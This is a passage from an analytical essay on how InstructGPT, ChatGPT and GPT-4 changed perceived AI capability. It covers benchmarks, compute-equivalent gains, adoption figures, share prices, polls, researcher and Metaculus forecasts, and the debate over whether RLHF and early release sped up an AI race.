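Part of the reason may be that a benchmark prompt, even without examples, is very different from a question typed by a member of the public. The DROP prompt contained an instruction, a passage, and lines that began "Question:" and "Answer:", which is plenty of guidance for a base model. Extra words also lower the score, so if the reference answer is "25 to 44", a full sentence containing those words scores lower than the answer alone. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit a model trained to please readers.

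A simpler reason the tests missed the improvement is that they covered little of what customers did. Question answering and classification made up about 18% of the prompts that OpenAI received, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN's data and another on T0, a similar collection of instructions drawn from academic tests. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively.

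### Converting the gain into training compute

Davidson and colleagues tried to put improvements like this on one scale. Their compute-equivalent gain asks how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on pretraining to get the same improvement. It takes three measurements:

1. the score p of a model trained with an amount of computation C;
2. the score p* of the same model after the improvement, such as tuning or a better prompt;
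3. the amount of computation C′ with which an unimproved model would reach p*.

The gain is C′/C. In the SuperGLUE comparison above, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, when given an example, beat a model trained with 26 times as much computation, so the gain from prompting with examples was more than 26. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the gain was only about 2.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that instruction tuning was equivalent to increasing a model's size more than 3,900-fold when judged by contractors' preferences and more than 130-fold on a few language tests, but they found no gain on many others. The top figure deserves little trust. Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic, because the training optimised for preference. They also reached it by multiplying two results: supervised tuning raised preferences by more than a 30-fold increase in size did,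 and reinforcement learning raised them by more than a 130-fold increase did. The GPT-3 models in the experiment differ in size by a factor of only about 135, so they could not be used to test a 3,900-fold increase directly. Elsewhere in the paper, Davidson and colleagues say they suspect that combined improvements yield less than such products imply.

The figure of 130 has a different weakness. It comes from two summarisation tests and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On summarisation, untuned GPT-3 scored 0.182 with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.196 with 175 billion, while the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 0.214. A rise of 0.03 therefore counts as a 130-fold increase in computation, mostly because extra computation barely raised scores on that test. (Ouyang and colleagues print identical scores for the two summarisation tests, so one set is probably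 a copying error.) Davidson and colleagues list this problem among their study's limitations, and add that they ran no experiments and relied on results other researchers had chosen to publish.

The measure shows that making GPT-3 bigger was a poor way to get it to follow instructions, but not that tuning made it thousands of times more capable.

### New capability, or access to capability already there

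OpenAI took the second view in a January 2022 post, which said that tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. It reasoned that tuning had little opportunity to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, the reinforcement learning run took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second), against 3,640 for GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues gave a lower share, about 0.3%, but they seem to have left out the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in.

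InstructGPT could also often follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs, although more than 96% of its tuning data was in English and very little concerned code. It could hardly have learned French or programming from so few examples, so it must have learned to apply what it already knew. But GPT-3 lost 71% of comparisons with InstructGPT even with a carefully chosen prompt, so either better prompts existed that nobody found in an hour, or tuning had added something that no prompt could supply.

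*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes two effects of post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining, including instruction tuning and RLHF. Post-training elicits a capability if it only makes the model more reliable at behaviour already within its reach, and creates one if it extends that reach. Written demonstrations and rewards can each have either effect, so the training method does not determine which has happened.

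Most recent work attributes more of a model's capability to pretraining than to later training. *EvoLM* (2025), a study of how the stages of training affect one another, cites research by Zhao and colleagues in which reinforcement learning amplified patterns the model had learned in pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) cites LIMA, a 2023 experiment in which 1,000 examples were enough to align a model with users' preferences, and concludes that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that pretraining did not supply. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), even retraining the whole model fails to add missing retrieval and reasoning skills unless it lasts about as long as pretraining did, which makes it effectively more pretraining.

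*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best scores developers reach after post-training rise steadily with the computation used to train a model. The scores of base models often don't, and a base model trained with more computation may score below one trained with less. If so, a base model's test scores can be a poor measure of its capability, and some of the apparent gain from tuning is a correction of that mismeasurement.

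I would not go as far as "no amount", and neither does Qu (2026). *Primitives and Paths* argues that the question can't be answered without knowing the state of the base model.

Qu trained three small language models on artificial tasks that combine several simple skills. Models that could perform every simple skill still failed to improve under reinforcement learning if they never produced a complete solution, because there was nothing to reward. After a modest amount of training on how to combine the skills, the models produced some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. In this setting, post-training gave the models a new ability to combine skills they had learned in pretraining. It is an open question whether the same holds for models thousands of times larger.

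Qu's test can be applied to the one case for which Ouyang and colleagues give a rate. GPT-3 answered the question about the program roughly half the time, so it could already produce a complete solution, and tuning made it do so more reliably.

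## The launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 to January 2023

By early 2022 OpenAI had models that could follow plain requests, but it sold them mainly to software developers. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), OpenAI first thought of a chat interface as a way to improve its models, not as a consumer product, because users' replies would keep showing whether the model had done what they wanted.

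### How OpenAI came to release it

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a system from December 2021 that searched the web and wrote answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team liked WebGPT's conversational format and put a similar interface on GPT-3.5, under the name "Chat with GPT-3.5".

Accounts of the early tests differ. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers did not take to the chatbot as the company had hoped, because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried building expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the data to train them. Schulman, however, told MIT Technology Review that testers had positive impressions. The Verge describes a trial with about 50 friends and relatives of the team. Fedus recalled that about 10% of them, or about five people, used the chatbot every day. Two testers,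 both company founders, kept it open for 12 to 16 hours a day. Perhaps most testers liked it but had no regular use for it.

OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, and staff were more excited about it than about ChatGPT. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that OpenAI set aside six months to make GPT-4 safer and released ChatGPT largely to collect feedback for that work. Some colleagues wanted to wait and build the chatbot on GPT-4. Schulman and Altman wanted an early release, and Schulman made the final decision around mid-November. He had argued against limiting the product to meetings, writing or coding.

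Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to succeed. In an internal poll, most staff guessed that between 10,000 and 50,000 people would use it, and when someone suggested one million, colleagues called that wildly optimistic. The Atlantic, which Willison quotes, reported that staff also bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (reprinted in Willison, 2025), and according to Business Insider, he expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

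Most of these accounts date from after the launch, when a story of modest beginnings suited the company. But Altman's posts on launch day also called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations. Kahn adds that a cynic might connect the launch with the large funding round OpenAI was then raising, though the company says the timing was a coincidence.

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the forecasts were bad partly because staff worked with the models so much that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders. Many were also comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, which the public had not seen.

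### What changed for the user

The usefulness-threshold rule compares p × V, the chance of success times the minutes a success saves, with e + c, the effort of asking plus the effort of checking. ChatGPT changed four things for an ordinary user, and each affected at least one of these terms.

| Change | Term it moved | What OpenAI offered before |
|---|---|---|
| A free web page, with no programming | e fell | a paid service for developers, with a website for trying it out |
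| A conversation that keeps its context | e fell for second attempts; p rose over the whole exchange | a text box in which the user had to keep the earlier text and add to it |
| Plain requests in place of crafted prompts | e fell; p rose for people who do not write good prompts | the same, from January 2022, but only on the API |
| Tuning on dialogue | p rose; c fell for some answers and rose for others | tuning on requests and single answers |

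Occasional users saved little money. People still had to open an OpenAI account, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted, but they no longer had to find and understand a site for developers. Ten minutes spent finding and learning a tool adds ten minutes to the first task but averages only six seconds a task over a hundred tasks, so removing that obstacle matters most for whether people try the tool at all.

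Because ChatGPT could use earlier messages as context, people could write requests that relied on them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, gives the example of a user who types only "10 more", which a model can interpret only if it has the earlier request.

A follow-up message saves more time when answers are quick to check. In a hypothetical case, a correct answer saves the user 30 minutes and the first answer is right half the time. When it is wrong, the user spends half a minute writing a follow-up, which raises the overall success rate to 70%. The extra successes save 6 minutes on average, but half the time the user also has to write the follow-up and check a second answer. If checking takes ten minutes, this extra work takes 5.25 minutes on average, so the net gain is only 0.75 minutes. If checking takes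 one minute, the extra work takes 0.75 minutes on average and the net gain is 5.25 minutes. Conversation therefore helped most with work that a user can judge quickly, such as a joke, a recipe or a reworded email.

Plain requests were the least new of the four changes, because OpenAI's API customers had been making them for ten months. Schulman told MIT Technology Review that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent", so it probably handled such requests somewhat better than earlier models did. It was still sensitive to wording, however. OpenAI warned in its launch post that ChatGPT might claim not to know something and then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question.

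Tuning on dialogue made it easier to check facts in some ways and harder in others. The launch post compares replies to a request about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he had come and was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit, so a user who had made a real mistake would have learned of it. But OpenAI also said that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense and was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Long, fluent answers take longer to check, and their errors are easier to miss.

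None of the four changes moved V.

### How many people came

ChatGPT launched with a blog post and a tweet from Altman. The Verge reports that users in Japan had overloaded the servers within hours. According to Kahn, people's uses for it in the first 24 hours included debugging code, writing a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, scripting an episode of *Seinfeld*, asking medical questions and doing homework.

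The best-known number, 100 million users in January 2023, came from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, who used Similarweb's estimates of web traffic (Reuters, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) reported from the bank's note that the underlying estimate was 123 million unique visitors in January, up 116% from the month before. That growth rate implies about 57 million visitors in December.

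| Date | Number | What it counts | Source and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | over 1 million | registered accounts | company statement, which Chatterji and colleagues repeat; no outside check |
| December 2022 | about 57 million | unique visitors in the month | calculated here from the growth rate UBS gave |
| January 2023 | 100 million or 123 million | monthly users or unique visitors | UBS estimate from web traffic |
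| January 2023 | about 13 million | unique visitors on an average day | Similarweb estimate |
| End of January 2023 | over 30 million | "users", not defined | The Verge, without a source |
| November 2023 | over 100 million | logged-in users in a week | OpenAI's own records |

OpenAI's figure is a count, though one person can open several accounts. The traffic figures are weaker evidence of use. Someone who visits on a phone and a laptop can count as two visitors, and traffic data would also include people who saw only the page saying ChatGPT was at capacity. Both errors inflate the estimate of users, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

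The Verge's 30 million is less than a third of the UBS figure. OpenAI's later figure of 100 million people a week in November 2023 is compatible with either number for January. The lower number would weaken the claim to a record, since UBS compared the time needed to reach 100 million monthly users, which it put at nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. Thirty million people in two months would still be hundreds of times what most OpenAI staff had guessed.

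These early users skewed toward men and people interested in technology. Chatterji and colleagues found that in the first few months, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. Wodecki cites Similarweb data in which the audience's main interests included developer software, electronics and technology. Many of these people could have tried GPT-3 earlier but apparently had not.

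Some early use was probably out of curiosity. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages from the first group of people to sign up declined somewhat during 2023 and began to grow again only in late 2024.

### How the makers and a rival explained it

Schulman's explanation, that ChatGPT was easier to reach and use, is the best known. Leike agreed that it was not a fundamentally more capable model, but said that OpenAI had made it "more aligned with what humans want to do with it". He called this amazing progress and thought the public was noticing it. On his account, people were right to see an advance, and standard tests did not measure it. He was less sure why ChatGPT had spread so fast, telling MIT Technology Review, "Like, honestly, we don't understand."

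Murati later made a remark to a16z that was close to Schulman's. She said the API and ChatGPT offered "fundamentally the same technology", perhaps with a small difference in the feedback training, yet people reacted to ChatGPT totally differently. She attributed this to the product being accessible, easy to use and in everyone's hands.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly innovative, although the public saw it as a revolution. He thought OpenAI had put it together well, but said that several other companies had similar technology. Meta competed with OpenAI and had withdrawn its own model, Galactica, two months earlier, so LeCun had reason to play ChatGPT down. But ChatGPT's makers agreed with him about the technique. Fedus said that OpenAI had not wanted to present ChatGPT as a big fundamental advance,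 and MIT Technology Review described it as an overnight sensation built on decades of research.

The makers' claims about test scores are fairly consistent with the published results. Their explanation of the public's reaction is harder to check, because they were guessing why millions of people reacted as they did, and they knew much less about those people than about the product.

### Separating the causes

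Comparison with other systems gives some evidence. Each system below had some of ChatGPT's features and lacked others.

| System | Free public page | Conversation | Model about as strong | Purpose | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on the API, from March 2022 | no | no | yes | any text task | little outside software |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | US adults only | yes | probably not | open-ended chat | poor |
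| Character.AI, September 2022 | yes | yes | unknown | invented or famous characters | modest |
| Galactica, November 2022 | yes | no | unknown | science | hostile; withdrawn within three days |
| ChatGPT | yes | yes | – | any text task | very large |

GPT-3.5 on the API is the most informative comparison because it came from the same company and shared ChatGPT's base model, so the base model cannot alone explain ChatGPT's rapid adoption. GPT-3 took about 24 months to reach a million signups, while ChatGPT took five days. GPT-3's waiting list explains part of that gap, but even if all million people had signed up in the seven months after OpenAI dropped the list, ChatGPT would have reached a million about 40 times faster.

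The API cannot show which of the other changes mattered, because ChatGPT introduced the chat page, the conversation format and the tuning on dialogue together. Separating their effects would have required OpenAI to randomly give some visitors an older model on the same page, and it has not reported doing so. text-davinci-003, which had similar feedback training but no chat page, might have served as a partial substitute, but it came out two days before ChatGPT, so anyone who tried it later had probably already heard of ChatGPT.

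Character.AI also offered free chat on a web page, so the purpose of the product may explain some of the difference in reception. Schulman similarly said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meena and LaMDA, Google's chatbots from before ChatGPT, took on personas and suited entertainment better than work such as rewriting code. BlenderBot 3 is only weak evidence for this explanation, because its model was probably also worse than ChatGPT's.

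Meta released Galactica 15 days before ChatGPT, so a sudden change in the public's appetite for AI cannot explain why Galactica failed and ChatGPT succeeded. Both invented facts, but Galactica was a tool for scientific work, was not conversational, and lacked OpenAI's tuning on human preferences. The comparison does not show which of these differences caused Galactica to fail.

The 50 testers had almost everything that the public got later, including the page, the conversation and the tuned model. About 10% of them used ChatGPT daily. In January 2023, the average day's visitors were 11% to 13% of the month's, depending on the monthly estimate. These measures differ, because an average day's visitors can include people who don't visit every day, and the tester figure is one person's recollection about five people. Still, these figures don't suggest that members of the public used ChatGPT more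 often than the testers, who had left OpenAI unsure of it. The large difference was in how many people tried it.

Word of mouth could have accounted for that difference by spreading news of the product, which OpenAI had done little to announce, and by showing newcomers what to ask, which Brockman's testers had not known. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling with screenshots of ChatGPT in the days after the launch. Anyone who saw one could copy the idea, which lowers e. Screenshots also show the best and funniest answers more often than the dull ones, so they would have made people overestimate p. In January 2023 Altman said that a first demonstration of such systems is very impressive, but that someone who has seen a hundred sees the weaknesses.

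It isn't possible to say what percentage of visits came from word of mouth. Similarweb classed 64% of desktop visits in January as direct, meaning the visitor did not arrive through a search, an advertisement or a link on another site. These visitors could include people who had heard the name from a friend as well as regular users coming back.

Another difficulty is that word of mouth multiplies the other causes. Suppose each new user of one product brings in two more, and each new user of a slightly less appealing product brings in 1.5. In the tenth round, the first product gains 1,024 new users for each one it started with, and the second gains 58. A referral rate one quarter lower therefore leads to about one eighteenth as many new users. ChatGPT grew from one million accounts to between 30 and 100 million users in eight weeks, doubling about every nine to twelve days. At that pace, a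 modest improvement in p or e could have produced most of the gap between ChatGPT and its predecessors.

Word of mouth can also hurt a product, as it did Galactica.

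## Markets, polls and forecasts after ChatGPT, and the arrival of GPT-4, 2023

Visitor numbers show that people tried ChatGPT, but not how much their views changed. Share prices, opinion polls, surveys of researchers and forecasting websites record what people believed before and after the launch. OpenAI had been selling ChatGPT's base model since March 2022, so if people changed their views only after 30 November, they were probably reacting to capability they had only just noticed. If they changed them earlier in the year, they may have been reacting to test scores.

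### Share prices

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, asked whether investors raised the value of companies whose employees do work that ChatGPT could speed up. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI sold as the model behind ChatGPT, score descriptions of 19,265 tasks in 923 US occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT alone would at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, and a company's exposure is the average across its occupations, weighted by the number of employees in each. IBM and Intuit ranked among the most exposed large companies, and Starbucks, Walmart and UPS among the least.

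Eisfeldt and colleagues then sorted shares into five groups by exposure and compared the top group with the bottom one from 30 November to 14 December 2022. After adjustment for market movements, the top group outperformed the bottom group by 0.44% a day, or almost 5% over the window. The daily gap was 4.7 times its standard error. With a fuller set of risk adjustments, the gap fell to 0.35% a day. Leaving out technology and professional services companies made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on companies that sell AI.

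The timing of the gap fits ChatGPT's release well. Eisfeldt and colleagues found no significant gap just before or just after the window, no trend in the three months before it, and no later reversal. But the window is a single stretch of eleven trading days, and a US inflation report and a Federal Reserve interest rate rise fell on its last two days. The exposure scores also use knowledge from 2023 about what language models can do, which investors did not have at the time.

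Large companies could already buy access to GPT-3.5 before December, so the gap should have opened earlier if investors had been valuing companies by what language models could do. Investors seem to have noticed an existing capability, although they may also have learned from ChatGPT's first weeks how readily ordinary employees would use such a tool.

The top group pulled ahead again in early March 2023, shortly before GPT-4 came out. Eisfeldt and colleagues think investors were anticipating a better model, but could not test this in the same way, because people already knew that GPT-4 existed and the news did not come out on a single day.

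### Public opinion

The Pew Research Center, which polls a random sample of US adults, asked about AI twelve days after ChatGPT's launch and found almost no change in the answers from a year earlier. It asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentages from Pew's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023).

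| Survey dates | More concerned | More excited | Equally both | Had heard or read "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 18 | 45 | – |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 15 | 46 | 26 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 10 | 36 | 33 |

The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so respondents may have had slightly different things in mind. The other two surveys used identical wording, so the 14-point rise in concern between them is harder to dismiss. Alec Tyson of Pew called the rise "a notable shift in public opinion" in an interview with TechNewsWorld.

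Pew asked how people felt about AI, not how capable they thought it was. Someone who had just discovered that a chatbot could write a decent essay might have become more excited, more concerned or both. The rise in concern also came during eight months that included the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful models, and public warnings from prominent researchers, and news coverage of these events probably contributed. But the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by only seven points, half as much as concern did, and Pew reported that concern had also grown among people already familiar with AI.

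### Researchers' forecasts

Surveys suggest that many AI researchers had not revised their expectations to match the test results, even though they could read those results as they came out and so should have been less surprised by ChatGPT than the public was. From June to August 2022, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). It repeated most of the questions in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the two surveys.

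The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves. The year by which the averaged curve reached a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it had moved only from 2061 to 2060.

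The exact dates depend heavily on how the question was worded. Half of the respondents named a year for each fixed probability, and the other half named a probability for each fixed year. In 2023 the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away, a larger difference than the 13-year move between surveys. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations, which sounds much the same, the 50% date was 2116. The move between surveys is more trustworthy than either survey's date, because both surveys mixed the two wordings in the same way. Even the second group's 34 years was shorter than the 37 years of the whole 2022 sample. Grace and colleagues also found that adding more conferences had no notable effect.

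The expected date for machines that can do everything moved 13 years earlier, but the average for 32 more specific tasks moved only one year earlier, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. Researchers expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so their dates had less room to move earlier.

Google had announced PaLM and GPT-3.5 was on sale by the time AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey, but researchers gave almost the same date for human-level AI as in 2016. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they also expected AI to take years to write a high school history essay or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. The blog judges that ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached both milestones within months. The 2016 panel had done better on the essay, expecting it in about 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander writes in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* that he "would be in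 awe of these people, if not for the second survey."

So researchers in mid-2022 were underrating models that their own field had already built. By autumn 2023 they were also responding to GPT-4, which was more capable than any model on sale a year earlier. The survey cannot show how much of the 13-year shift came from each cause.

### Forecasting sites, before and after

Forecasters who followed benchmarks had their largest surprise before ChatGPT. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, predicted the best scores any model would reach by June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU, but the best score was 68%. On MATH, a set of school mathematics contest problems, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best score was 50%. According to Planned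 Obsolescence, Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower.

In mid-2022, Steinhardt made new predictions of MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th. After he had adjusted to the 2022 results, the scores from the year that included ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about what he expected.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions submitted by the public, showed a similar early surprise. One question asks when a "weakly general AI" will be publicly known, meaning a single system that can, for instance, solve the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) describes the forecast date as having drifted around the 2040s for about a year before it "plummeted to 2033" within a week,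 the sharpest correction in the question's two years. The drop came as OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2, Google announced PaLM, and DeepMind published Chinchilla, a paper showing that developers had been using their training computation inefficiently.

Greg Colbourn, commenting under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), traced earlier swings in the Metaculus AGI forecast. New Savanna (2022), a personal blog, recorded the forecast in April and again after ChatGPT's release. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, and The Decoder, in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, reported it after GPT-4's release. Not all of these sources name the Metaculus question, but their figures are consistent.

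| When | Expected date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | Colbourn |
| October 2021 | as late as 2047 | Colbourn |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | another commenter in the same discussion |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | New Savanna |
| 9 December 2022 | if ChatGPT moved it, "not by much" | New Savanna |
| 24 March 2023 | a little over two years away | Leong |
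| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | The Decoder |

The forecast date moved about ten years earlier in spring 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and about seven years earlier again over the following year. The first change partly reversed a move to later dates, since the forecast had been just as early in August 2020. The second change was larger as a share of the remaining wait. Forecasters nearly halved the wait in April 2022, from about 20 years to ten and a half, and had cut it to under three by spring 2023. None of these people recorded a figure between late April and December 2022, so the effect of the MATH result in June is unknown. The 9 December figure was recorded only nine days after ChatGPT's launch.

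People looking at the same chart disagreed about when opinion had changed. In the comments on Leong's post, which mostly concern a more demanding Metaculus question about general AI, one person described an inverted V that turned in December 2021 for no obvious reason. Another saw one steep revision in early 2022 and little change since. A third thought the chart was too noisy to name a month. Someone else extended a line through the forecasts made since the start of 2022, which put the arrival of general AI at Halloween 2023, but it did not arrive by then.

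### People who already knew the models

People who had used GPT-3 or its successors come closest to a control group, because ChatGPT gave them a new interface but little new capability. In an online discussion soon after the launch, one person wrote that their estimate for general AI had hardly moved, although they now expected narrower but socially disruptive AI sooner. Another said that nearly everything ChatGPT could do had been possible with GPT-3, given more careful handling. A third had barely changed their estimate because they had seen other language models, but said that ChatGPT made short timelines "feel a lot more real". These are a few volunteers on a forum, and some may have understated their surprise to seem well informed, but their accounts fit New Savanna's reading of Metaculus.

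Critics often said that people who revised their views after ChatGPT were reacting to old news, because GPT-3 and its successors had already shown what was possible. One commenter on Leong's post answered that for most people the public release was new information. Earlier reports about general AI had sounded as breathless as crypto scams, the commenter said, and only direct use could distinguish a system that worked from one that didn't, such as IBM's Watson. This seems right to me, at least for people outside the field. A published benchmark score is good evidence only to someone who can tell whether the test is fair and the developer honest, while anyone can ask a chatbot about a subject they know well. People who revised their views late may have been waiting for evidence they could check.

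### GPT-4: scores and impressions rise together

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, against about 70% for GPT-3.5, so it made less than half as many errors. Planned Obsolescence compares this with the 89.8% that an expert in each subject would be expected to score. OpenAI's own report also gave gains on other tests, including a rise from 48% to 67% on HumanEval's programming problems and from 57% to 92% on GSM8K's school arithmetic word problems.

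Epoch AI found that GPT-4 was roughly on the long-run trend when measured against GPT-3, but it was well ahead of the trend when measured against GPT-3.5, the model most people had been using. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives METR's time horizons as nine seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and five minutes for GPT-4. The horizon grew by a factor of four in the 22 months from GPT-3 until GPT-3.5 went on sale, when a seven-month doubling time predicts nearly nine. It grew by a factor of eight in the next twelve months, when the trend predicts 3.3, a difference a little outside METR's usual margin of error. People who first used GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT saw the same eightfold gain after only three and a half months, when the trend predicts a factor of 1.4.

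In Obsolete's account, the release of GPT-4 was perhaps more significant to insiders than that of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 had been little more than a useful proof of concept, whereas GPT-4 seemed good enough to build on, and Duolingo, Khan Academy, Stripe and Morgan Stanley were among the organisations that put it into products. In terms of the usefulness threshold, GPT-4 raised p, the chance of success, for people who already had easy access. A funder of AI research wrote in a Planned Obsolescence post that many researchers they had talked to were surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning. These researchers had already seen the free version of ChatGPT, so the interface can't explain their surprise.

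Not everyone who followed the field was surprised. One commenter had expected GPT-4 in 2021, after OpenAI's yearly releases in 2019 and 2020, and found the model close to what they had predicted in the days before it appeared. For the general public, GPT-4 was probably a smaller event than ChatGPT, because OpenAI at first offered it in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers. People who compared answers without seeing the models' names preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 Turbo. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) put the rating gap at 82 points, equivalent to GPT-4 winning about 62% of contests.

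The best-known claim about GPT-4 was that it had passed the US bar exam at about the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 had been near the 10th. They scored 298 and 213 out of 400, respectively. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later showed that the 90th percentile figure was based on results from February sittings, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. He estimated that GPT-4 would rank below the 69th percentile overall in a July sitting, and at about the 48th on the essays. Among candidates who had passed, he estimated that it would rank at the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

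Martínez's correction ranks GPT-4 much lower among human test takers, but it leaves most of the improvement over GPT-3.5 intact. GPT-4's score of 298 passes in every state that uses this version of the exam, while GPT-3.5's 213 passes in none. The original headline combined a large real gain with a flattering comparison group, and readers without the exam statistics could not tell the two apart.

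### Would holding back have been safer?

Between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, AI safety researchers argued about whether making language models easy to use had been a mistake. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI before founding a safety nonprofit, defended that work in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that if developers avoided RLHF, people would underrate AI for longer, so progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Safety researchers call capability that exists but is not yet used an overhang.

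The records of 2022 and 2023 support the first half of his argument. Investors and many researchers underrated models that they could read about or buy, then abruptly revised their views after a usable product appeared. Forecasting sites did better, but few people watch them. When Leong asked whether the falling Metaculus dates might be the "fire alarm" for general AI, one person replied that most governments don't know the site exists. Obsolete says that ChatGPT did more than anything else to alert the world to how far language models had come, and that GPT-4's arrival so soon afterward made people feel that policymakers should act.

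Christiano's critics argued that ChatGPT brought money and rivals into the field, and that a race leaves less time to make systems safe. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Microsoft announced a new investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI in January 2023, though OpenAI had already been raising money when it launched ChatGPT. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had no real competition at the launch and essentially created the generative AI industry, in which rivals now release stronger models almost every month.

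Part of the disagreement was about RLHF itself. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on written examples of good conversations, in which case RLHF had done little to start the race. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed and thought this was probably the crux. He argued that such examples would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over what the chatbot said, and that earlier chatbots had failed for lack of such control. The InstructGPT experiments give his view some support, because reinforcement learning raised people's ratings well beyond what training on written answers had achieved. But those experiments measured how much people liked single answers, and nobody tested the version of ChatGPT that Christiano had in mind.

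Even if they agreed about that, they could still disagree about which harm matters more. Suppose capability grows by one unit a year. If developers release a product every year, the public faces three one-unit surprises in three years. If they hold everything back until the third year, it faces one three-unit surprise. Suppose also that releasing products attracts enough investment to speed up growth by a fifth. Each yearly surprise is then 1.2 units, and capability after three years is 3.6 units instead of 3. Yearly release is better if the danger is sudden change that institutions can't absorb, and worse if the danger is reaching a certain level of capability before anyone knows how to control it. The one-fifth figure is invented, and the real one is unknown because it depends on how much of the investment after ChatGPT would have come anyway.

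Frequent releases warn people only if they keep paying attention. Obsolete argues that releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4 so close together set expectations so high that the media and the public came to dismiss later, smaller improvements.

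## Reasoning models and DeepSeek R1, September 2024 to January 2025

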